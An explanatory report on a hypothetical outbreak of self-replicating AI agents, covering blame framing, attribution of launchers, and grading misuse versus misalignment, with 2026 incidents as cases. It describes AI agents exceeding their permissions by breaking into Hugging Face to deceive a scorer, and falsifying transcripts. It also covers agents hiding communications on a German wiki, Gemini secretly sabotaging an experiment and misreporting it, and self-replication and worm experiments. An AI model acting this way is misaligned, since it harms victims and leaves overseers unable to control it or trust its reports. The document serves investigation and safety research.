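# Framing and attribution contests after an outbreak of self-sustaining AI agents

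## What an outbreak would be, and why its cause would be disputed

An outbreak of self-sustaining AI agents is a hypothetical event in which AI programs spread across the internet to machines whose owners have not agreed to host them, and keep running without anyone paying their bills. As of early December 2026, nobody has confirmed one, but researchers have built most of the components inside closed test networks. In 2026, agents from leading AI companies also broke into other people's computers several times. People would disagree about whether an outbreak was a crime, a prank, an attack by a foreign state, the result of publishing powerful models for anyone to download, or AI systems following goals of their own. Police, regulators, reporters and AI companies would each act on the account they believed, often before much evidence was available.

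### Agents, models and two kinds of failure

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most agents depend on somebody to pay for their computing, and they stop when that person closes the account. A *self-sustaining agent* obtains the computing power and money it needs without a person supplying them.

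Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the path from one to the other as four levels. At level 1 the agent has tools, but a person supplies everything it runs on. At level 2 it controls its own money, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and expects to earn at least what it spends:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's revenue over some period and $C_{\text{op}}$ is its running cost over the same period, including the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. A level 2 agent is still easy to stop, because shutting down its one host ends it, whatever its balance. At level 3 the agent starts copies of itself elsewhere, so shutting down any single machine no longer stops it. At level 4 it also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

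An *outbreak* is a population of self-sustaining agents that spreads across machines without the consent of the machines' owners. Its *launcher* is the person or organisation that started the agents, whether or not they intended the spread.

Much would depend on whether the agents ran on a closed or an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch what customers do and cut them off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained parameters, or weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. Developers of both kinds add *guardrails*, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, but these offer little protection against a determined person with their own copy of an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center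 for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

*Misuse* is harm that an AI system does because a person directed it to. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developer and user did not intend. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server to find the answers to a test is misaligned in its means, even though it is pursuing the end its user set.

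### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and surviving

During 2026 the phrase "rogue AI" came to cover quite different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. *Breaking in* is unauthorised access to somebody's system, which human criminals and ordinary malware also gain every day. *Breaking out* is an agent getting past the limits of the environment meant to hold it, such as a sealed test network. Both have happened, and Sourbut's running example of them is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a public library of open-weight models, which came to light in July 2026. The other two types, which Sourbut treats as hypothetical but perhaps near, are *full escape*, in which a system ends up running beyond its developer's control, and *insider infiltration*, in which a system works against an organisation from a trusted position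 inside it.

The Hugging Face case was not the only one. Scientific American, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed three such incidents that August and stressed that the agents had acted against real systems and that no one had specifically authorised those actions.

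An agent that gets out of a test is still far from being able to sustain itself outside it. If the agent runs on a closed model, that model stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off.

An outbreak needs something that is not among Sourbut's four types, namely lasting survival. Qu and colleagues offer a usable test for it, a race between two rates:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

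The population persists when new working copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. A model that copied itself to an outside server and lost that server the next day would have escaped but not survived.

Open-weight models have nothing to escape from, because their weights already sit on computers all over the world. An outbreak that ran on one could skip both breaking out and full escape, and consist of repeated break-ins and survival. So it is only mildly reassuring that no closed model is known to have fully escaped.

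### How close the world is

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an agent can copy an AI model onto a machine it has broken into. The team at Palisade Research placed an agent on one machine in an isolated network, alongside a second machine running a deliberately vulnerable web application. They told the agent in a single prompt to break into the second machine and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

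| Model | Type | Released | Successes in runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | – | 9 of 47 (19%) |
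| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% between releases nine months apart. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The smaller of the two Chinese Qwen models, running on a single data-centre graphics chip (GPU), did as well as GPT-5.4.

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and refusals were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124. For a closed model, excluding refusals overstates the danger a customer would find. For an open-weight model, excluding them seems about right, since an owner can work to remove the refusals.

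Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights sit on their developers' servers, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen, an open model, instead. A closed model could therefore start a population that runs on an open one. Investigators who identified the model on an infected machine would not necessarily have identified the model that broke in first.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies can make copies. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment. In a longer series of trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the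 second step and 6% at the third.

Each of these targets had one easily exploited flaw and no layers of defence. The agents were also following instructions, so Air and colleagues describe their study as one of *capability* (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and not of *propensity* (whether it would try unprompted). They cite earlier experiments for signs of propensity under particular conditions. In one, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when placed under operational pressure.

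Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested something closer to an outbreak. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. The Toronto-led team built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new approach for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 hosts. These included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, all seeded with weaknesses common in real corporate networks. On average the worm took control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended.

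Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they have restricted access to its code, so the experiment does not show how long such a worm would last against defenders hunting it. It does suggest how agents could support themselves, because the worm ran its model on the machines it captured, which brought the attacker's cost for each new infection to zero.

Earning money is the weakest part of the case for self-sustaining agents, and Qu and colleagues concede that the evidence is thin. One of their examples is an agent that made about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and they cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs on which agents completed only 2.5% of the work. Agents have improved quickly since then. But an agent that steals its computing hardly needs to earn, because theft pushes $C_{\text{op}}$ towards zero and almost any revenue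 then covers it. An outbreak could therefore happen before agents can support themselves through legitimate work.

In October 2026 Anthropic published its own estimate of how soon AI models could spread by copying themselves. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that small models may be only months from copying themselves onto small devices, and that Anthropic expects such a replicator to be "challenging to shut down". The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives more detail in *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026). Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps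 but made mistakes when combining them. A model of 9 billion parameters ran the necessary software on eight of nine types of hardware. Spread would probably be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but there would be no central point from which to stop it. Anthropic expected small models to manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a fully uncontrolled replicator. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) still described this as a future event in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, and no confirmed case has surfaced since.

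### Why people would disagree about it

A *frame* is an account of an event that covers what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what people should do about it. A *framing contest* is a struggle between actors to get their own frames accepted. The standard treatment is *Crisis exploitation*, a 2009 article by the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell. They observe that a major emergency puts politicians' careers and existing policies at risk. Governments and their critics respond by trying to escape blame, gain political strength and promote the policies they support.

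The actors in such a contest dispute how significant the event was, what caused it and who is responsible. Some may treat it as a mishap, others as a threat to basically sound arrangements, and others as proof that those arrangements were deeply flawed. Those in charge tend to blame outside forces that nobody could have controlled, while critics look for failures inside the system. Actors fight so hard over causes partly because the cause largely determines who is held responsible.

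The agent incidents of 2026 set off small contests of this kind. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to people, who had relaxed some of the normal controls, underestimated the model and built a test that rewarded reaching an objective. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the same event the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. The two positions partly overlap, because the Loughborough expert also thought that the agents' skill at combining weaknesses across several systems deserved serious attention, and objected only to treating it as a sign that they intended to escape.

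Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies escape responsibility. Higgins was responding to later disclosures that OpenAI agents had entered Australian and US government databases, and supports the argument with two claims, that AI cannot take independent actions at all and that OpenAI does not appear to have barred its agents from breaking into outside servers. The second claim is enough to support the argument about blame, because a company that leaves a dangerous system unrestrained is answerable for what follows, however much or little agency the system has.

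### Five accounts and three questions

People would offer at least five explanations for an outbreak and argue as if only one could be right, even though the explanations do not all answer the same question.

| Account | What its supporters would claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | Criminals released the agents to make money | Who launched the agents? |
| Prank | Somebody released them for amusement, curiosity or attention | Who launched the agents? |
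| Foreign attack | A state, or a group working for one, released them | Who launched the agents? |
| Reckless release | A developer published an open-weight model that could do this | What made the outbreak possible? |
| AI goals | The agents follow ends that no person gave them | What are the agents pursuing now? |

Crime, prank and foreign attack are competing explanations because each implies a different kind of launcher, though a state can hire criminals and a prankster can turn to extortion. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought criminals with AI agents were a bigger concern than AI running wild. This amounts to a plausible forecast about who would launch the agents, but it leaves open what the criminals' agents would do a month after release.

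Critics could make the charge of reckless release no matter who launched the agents. Others could say that unpatched machines or the choices of closed-model developers made the outbreak possible. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. After an outbreak, critics would surely bring up both decisions.

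Every agent has a launcher, even if it was a company running a routine test that it never intended any agent to escape. Saying "the AI did it" does not identify that launcher. The AI-goals account describes the agents' present conduct, which can change after launch.

Suppose a student downloads an open-weight model, strips out its guardrails and tells it, as a joke, to copy itself as widely as it can and leave a silly message on every machine. After a weekend the student loses interest. Qu and colleagues anticipate that an agent that obtains its own resources may keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. Copies that secure more computing power last longer than copies that spend their effort on silly messages. Agents are also getting better at passing their adaptations on to later copies, according to Anthropic findings that 凤凰网 reported. After some months, most of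 the surviving agents might be those that put their own upkeep first, a goal that neither the student nor the model's developer chose.

In that case the launch was a prank, an open-weight release made it possible, and the agents are now misaligned, so three of the five accounts are true together. Nobody has yet observed such a drift, and seven generations in a week, the most that Guan and colleagues recorded, are too few to show how agents' aims would change over months. Misuse could also occur without any misalignment, if a criminal gang's agents did exactly what the gang told them for as long as they ran.

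Arresting the student would settle who launched the agents, but not what they were now doing or why, and it might not stop any of the copies.

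## Establishing who launched the agents

*Attribution* means tracing an infected machine back to a launcher such as that student. Investigators would have to establish five things: that AI agents did the damage, which model they ran on, which account or machine started them, who controlled that account or machine, and whether that party was working for somebody else. Different organisations hold the evidence for different steps, and some have good reasons not to share it.

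### What changes when the attacker is an agent

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan wrote the standard account of how investigators attribute ordinary hacking, *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). They argue that an attack's traceability is a matter of degree, and that investigators reduce uncertainty on three levels. At the tactical level, investigators use technical evidence, such as code and logs, to work out how the attack was possible. At the operational level, they combine those findings into a picture of the whole attack and a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, they judge who was responsible and why. How much they can establish depends on their time, their resources and the attacker's skill.

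Rid and Buchanan had human attackers in mind. People keep office hours, make mistakes typical of their native language and reuse favourite tools, and investigators have often used these habits to trace code to a particular team. Agents work around the clock and write in the style of their model, whoever launched them, so much of the evidence that used to help identify the attacker can now identify only the model. But agents also leave far more text behind than human hackers do, including plans, notes to one another and sometimes a record of their reasoning. Unlike a human hacker, who knows they are hacking, the person who launched an agent may have no idea what it is doing.

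| What to establish | Main evidence | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents did it | Speed and number of actions, notes left by agents | Victims, owners of affected websites | People can pose as agents, and simple scripts are fast too |
| Which model they ran | Developer's activity logs, weights found on infected machines | Closed-model developers, owners of infected machines | Agents can give a false name, and one model can install another |
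| Which account or machine started them | Sign-up details, network addresses, server rental | AI developers, cloud companies | Agents use stolen accounts and open new ones |
| Who controlled it | Payments, identity checks, the original instructions, seized devices | Payment firms, police, the launcher | The account holder may be another victim |
| Who sponsored that party | Money, orders, links to earlier operations | Intelligence agencies, police, some AI developers | Great skill no longer implies a large team |

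An outbreak would attract people posing as agents. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* describes how an experimenter named O'Reilly gained control of a verified account on Moltbook, a network meant for AI agents. The account appeared to belong to xAI's chatbot Grok. A message signed with an agent's name is therefore poor evidence that an agent wrote it.

A message that an agent did write is not much better as evidence of the model behind it. Models learn from text that other models produced, and can get their own names wrong. In late 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 told users it was ChatGPT. Behaviour can mislead as well. Agents leaving notes for each other was not a reliable sign of OpenAI's models, though it would have been natural to treat it as one after July 2026. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* points out that agents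 in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had also turned a public code repository into a message board.

Tracing the accounts that agents use often leads to bystanders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used its users' credentials, stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer, and relayed traffic through a program that a third party was running on a rented cloud service. Agents can also open accounts of their own. IST recounts a test in which Mythos 5 needed an account on a software-publishing site. After failing to get money for a phone number, it found a free email provider and completed the registration with details that could not have identified whoever launched it.

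Payments may be more useful, at least at the beginning. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, at level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale, may eventually cover its costs from what it earns, but somebody usually has to put in the first money. Cryptocurrency ledgers are mostly public, so investigators can often find that first deposit. To link the deposit to a person, they need an exchange that checked its customer's identity, and the money might have been stolen.

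Tracing a launcher to a sponsor has also become harder because an operation's scale and skill, which investigators have long treated as hints of state backing, are now weaker evidence of it. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes a campaign of about seven weeks in early 2026 against nine Mexican government targets. It attributes the campaign to a single operator with no known link to a state, who used two AI platforms to do work that had previously required a team. Developers of closed models can sometimes help identify a sponsor because they see many accounts at once. In June 2026, OpenAI linked a cluster of ChatGPT accounts it had banned to actors based in China, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*. Their location does not prove that the Chinese government gave the orders.

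### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on its own models with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had some warning. On 27 June an alert led staff to discover agents misbehaving in the same test, and responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. On 8 July agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

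Hugging Face knew none of this background. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company based this on its analysis of more than 17,000 logged events, spread across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. It ran the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. It said it did not know which model had powered the agents, but supposed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model (a closed model tricked past its guardrails) or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

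On 17 July OpenAI, which had launched the agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether Hugging Face's attacker had reached OpenAI's data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, later told a conference that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face went public.

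The discovery began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity inside the company's research systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. These attacks had not been part of the Hugging Face break-in, and the responders saw no connection between the two. They shut down the tests and began going through the files that agents had left in an outside storage account.

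On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It added that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that nobody had yet publicly attributed the attack, and warned that state hackers and criminals were starting to develop their own agent tools.

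OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own and had been running in an internal test. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that agents were responsible, but both of its guesses about which model they ran on were wrong. The guesses were sensible, but each assumed that an outsider had bypassed or removed a model's guardrails in order to attack. Neither allowed for a developer that had lowered the guardrails itself and then lost track of its agents. Better technical analysis would probably not have helped much, because the main model was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff had ever used, and outside investigators could not have recognised its style. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a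 non-profit that evaluates AI models, later attributed about 95% of the agents involved to that prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A comparison of records settled the matter. The stolen credentials, the storage account and the server name each appeared in both the victim's records and OpenAI's. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation. For instance, a third party could have hijacked the server named in the victim's logs. All three together left little room for doubt, and because OpenAI's records linked the machines to particular test runs, the model, the machine and the responsible organisation became clear almost at once. OpenAI had no sponsor behind it, so the fifth step did not apply.

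Luck played a large part in this. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the company would have had no alert to investigate that day. Hugging Face might still have followed up the server name and asked OpenAI, but it would have had to treat a customer and partner as a suspect. In an outbreak, every company that has recently run agents with reduced safeguards should search its own logs straight away, even without evidence that it was involved.

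### The German wiki

About six weeks later, outside researchers identified a launcher without access to its records. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and used it to pass each other messages. The researchers had gone looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack and came across the wiki in late August.

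*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up some of their edits on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 more in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July. This activity was visible in the wiki's public edit history for two months before anyone outside noticed it. Counts of the agents' total edits range from more than 15,000 to about 17,000, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 different names.

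The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's:

- About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name.
- The agents were working on obscure technical questions of the kind that AI companies use to train and test models, as Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, explain. Several companies run tests like that.
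- According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. So do a great many other customers.
- The site's logs showed traffic from a tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. A visit shows interest in a page and does not prove authorship.

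*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after those visits. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down, which a company that had merely stumbled on somebody else's agents could not have done. The inference is a good one, though it was still circumstantial when the researchers published on 4 September. OpenAI first replied that it could not comment on a report it had not seen. The next day it settled the question of who had launched the agents by referring to "our agents" in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full.

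Unlike Hugging Face, these researchers identified the responsible organisation without knowing which model the agents ran on, and OpenAI's statement did not name one. Investigators of an outbreak do not have to complete the steps in order. If a cloud company can tell them who rented the first server, they can identify the model later.

The same methods worked less well once the search widened. Other investigators searched other sites for distinctive strings of text, usernames and questions from the German wiki. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six individuals or groups. Everyone they spoke to had counted more than ten new sites, but the totals differed and the reporters could not verify every claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautions that most of the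 new sites had no confirmed link to any company. Matching text can show that the same agents, or agents in contact with them, visited two websites, but not who launched them unless the launcher is already known for one of the sites. Hoaxers can copy the strings once researchers publish them, so finds reliably dated to before publication deserve more weight.

Investigators also had to decide whether they were dealing with one group of agents or two. The wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers both belonged to OpenAI and were active in overlapping months. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that researchers think they were separate swarms, because only the wiki agents had permission to browse the web. What looks like one outbreak could likewise be several with different launchers, in which case evidence about one population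 would not help officials identify who launched another.

### When no developer holds the records

OpenAI could confirm its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day because it had run the model itself, as developers of closed models generally do. After news of the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. IST reports that it found six in which Claude had reached the open internet, leading to unauthorised access at three outside organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Developers normally also have billing details and network addresses for paying customers.

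The developer of an open-weight model has none of this for copies that other people run. A library that distributes the model may have records of which accounts downloaded it, but a huge number of people download a popular model, and some share copies elsewhere.

Identifying the model may be easier in this case. If agents run an open-weight model on the machines they capture, each machine holds a copy of the weights, which investigators can compare with the published versions. An exact match identifies the model, while a near match suggests that somebody altered it, perhaps to remove its guardrails. But anyone can download the published weights, so a match does little to narrow down who launched the agents. The model on the machine may also differ from the one that broke in first, as in some of Air and colleagues' tests.

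Investigators would have to work backwards from one infected machine to the one that infected it, until they reached the first. Police retracing a chain like the one Air and colleagues' agents made across four countries might need logs from a different owner and help from a different government at every link. Many owners would have wiped their machines by then, which is sensible but destroys the trail. In the first days of an outbreak, officials should ask victims to copy their disks before cleaning them.

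The first machine the agents ran on matters more than any later one for identifying who launched them. Agents like Guan and colleagues' worm, which run their model on captured computers, generate no rental bills as they spread, but the launcher must first own, rent or steal a computer for them to start on. That machine may also hold the launcher's original instructions, perhaps the only text involved that a person wrote. Even those instructions could mislead investigators, because a careful launcher might have a model draft them in a foreign language.

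### How far to trust the agents' own records

Software that runs an agent usually keeps a transcript of the agent's commands, their results and sometimes its reasoning. Transcripts are tempting to investigators because they seem complete. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another.

METR found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that agents had falsified entries. These entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or a result that the command had not produced. All were small experiments and easy to spot. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the software they believed would grade their test, not human investigators. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

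METR thinks the true share of falsified transcripts is somewhat above 7%, because its automated search missed several cases. It could not rule out subtler falsification, but argued that agents able to hide their tracks completely would also have left evidence of half-successful attempts, and it found none. That argument is persuasive for an incident lasting a few days, but it would be weaker for an outbreak lasting months, because the machines that held evidence of early, clumsy attempts might no longer exist.

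Some records were also missing. To test how complete its collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The agents could have altered or deleted messages, though METR saw no sign that they had and thought it unlikely.

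There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents once overlooked a large amount of data, once invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Investigators of an outbreak would do better to use a model from a different developer and to have people read the passages on which an accusation depends.

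Victims' accounts can rest on the same kind of record. Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, reconstructed from the agents' logs on an outside computing service. Those logs are valuable, but the attackers produced them.

In an outbreak, agents would often control the whole of an infected machine, including its logs, so investigators should give more weight to records the agents could not reach, such as a network operator's traffic data, a cloud company's bills or a backup the victim stored offline. If the agents may have reached every record, the next best check is whether records from different organisations agree. To fake the match that OpenAI and Hugging Face found on 20 July, the agents would have had to plant the same false details in both companies' records.

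## Separating the launcher's instructions from the agents' own aims

After investigators identify who launched a group of agents, they still have to find out what the launcher told the agents to do. OpenAI launched the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it never told them to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal gang had ordered the same attack, it could have left much the same traces on the victim's servers. To tell misuse from misalignment, investigators have to compare the agents' actions with the instructions they received.

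### Four grades of departure from instructions

| Grade | What the agents did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordered harm | Carried out a harmful act that a person asked for | One operator directs two AI platforms against Mexican government systems |
| 2. Harmful means to an ordered end | Pursued the assigned goal by a harmful method nobody asked for, with no clear sign that they recognised a limit | An assistant asked about a full fitness class removes a stranger from the waiting list |
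| 3. Conduct against known limits | Pursued the assigned goal by a method they recognised as out of bounds | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 4. An aim that outlives or replaces the task | Worked towards an end nobody assigned, or carried on after the task was over | In a simulation, a model sabotages an experiment it had objected to |

Ordered harm is misuse, and the other three grades are misalignment in the broad sense. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating suspicious AI behaviour, limits the word to cases in which the system knowingly violated the user's intent. Harm that the system did not recognise counts as a mistake. Two experts can therefore agree on every fact of a grade two incident and still disagree about whether it was misalignment.

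The example for grade four comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed models in fictional workplaces and looked for bad conduct. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on an AI research project and objected that a planned change to another model would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent. The project's leader overruled the objection. Gemini secretly replaced the change with one that did nothing, then reported that the run had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions.

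The grades measure how far an action departs from instructions, not how much harm it does. Lynch and colleagues also simulated a startup founder who was hiding from his investors that he had paid himself $35,000. When he asked GPT-5.5 to remove the payment from a company record, it did so, which was harmful but followed his instructions. In another run, he told GPT-5.5 to stop taking actions, and it then warned the investors not to rely on his figures. That warning is grade four, though many people would prefer it to obedience. One agent's actions can also have different grades, so investigators should grade each action before they grade an incident.

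### How to grade an incident

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. An agent can have "aims" in this sense without having feelings or a human kind of will. Investigators can look for such a factor in five steps.

1. *Recover the instructions.* These include the opening prompt, any standing instructions that accompany every task, and whatever the user typed later. Investigators should also collect messages from other agents, because an agent may treat those as orders. A launcher's recollection is a poor substitute for the saved text, since one stray phrase can change what a model does.

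2. *Sort the agents' actions.* Each action is one that the instructions ordered, permitted, forbade or did not mention. People will mostly argue about the actions that the instructions did not mention. Permission to use a tool, such as an open internet connection, is not permission for everything the tool makes possible.

3. *Read the agents' stated reasoning.* Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can search it for signs that an agent recognised a limit, or saw a harmless alternative and passed over it. Lynch and colleagues use this evidence cautiously, because written reasoning may not reflect what drove the model. In one experiment that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes, sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail.

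4. *Rerun the model with the instructions changed.* Investigators restore the starting conditions, alter one instruction at a time and count how often the conduct recurs. If one clarifying sentence ends it, the agents had probably misread an ambiguous order. This step requires saved transcripts, a snapshot of the files and access to the same model. An outbreak on an open-weight model would be easier to study in this respect, because investigators could take a copy from an infected machine and run it in a sealed laboratory without any developer's permission.

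5. *Check whether the behaviour outlasts the task.* Investigators can give test agents the thing they seek, or cancel the task, and see whether they stop. In a live outbreak, they can look for copies that have finished the launcher's task, or can no longer complete it, and record how those copies spend their computing time. Persistence points to grade four only if nobody ordered it. Agents whose launcher told them to copy themselves forever are still obeying.

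*If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes an example in which researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, a coding task. An automatic check stopped the model from saving its work until it had fixed many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the check. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The researchers then tested that explanation. When they reduced the number of errors, the model dodged the check less often, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When they described the situation in the third person and asked for advice, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had apparently understood the task. Finally, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to pick a narrow review after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that the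 laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that the model might have recognised the last test as a test. On the four grades, this case is on the border between harmful means and conduct against known limits.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, applied several of these steps when they investigated a real incident. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

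OpenAI had told each agent to break into a piece of software using only one specified flaw, and to retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag, as proof. It also told the agents that they would fail if they used any other approach. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Many did not want to rely on the calculated flag, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer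 worked so they could deceive it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI never had the transcripts checked in this way, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. A real company was broken into because hundreds of agents were trying to get past a check that did not exist. Without the transcripts, investigators would have been very unlikely to infer this motive from the damage.

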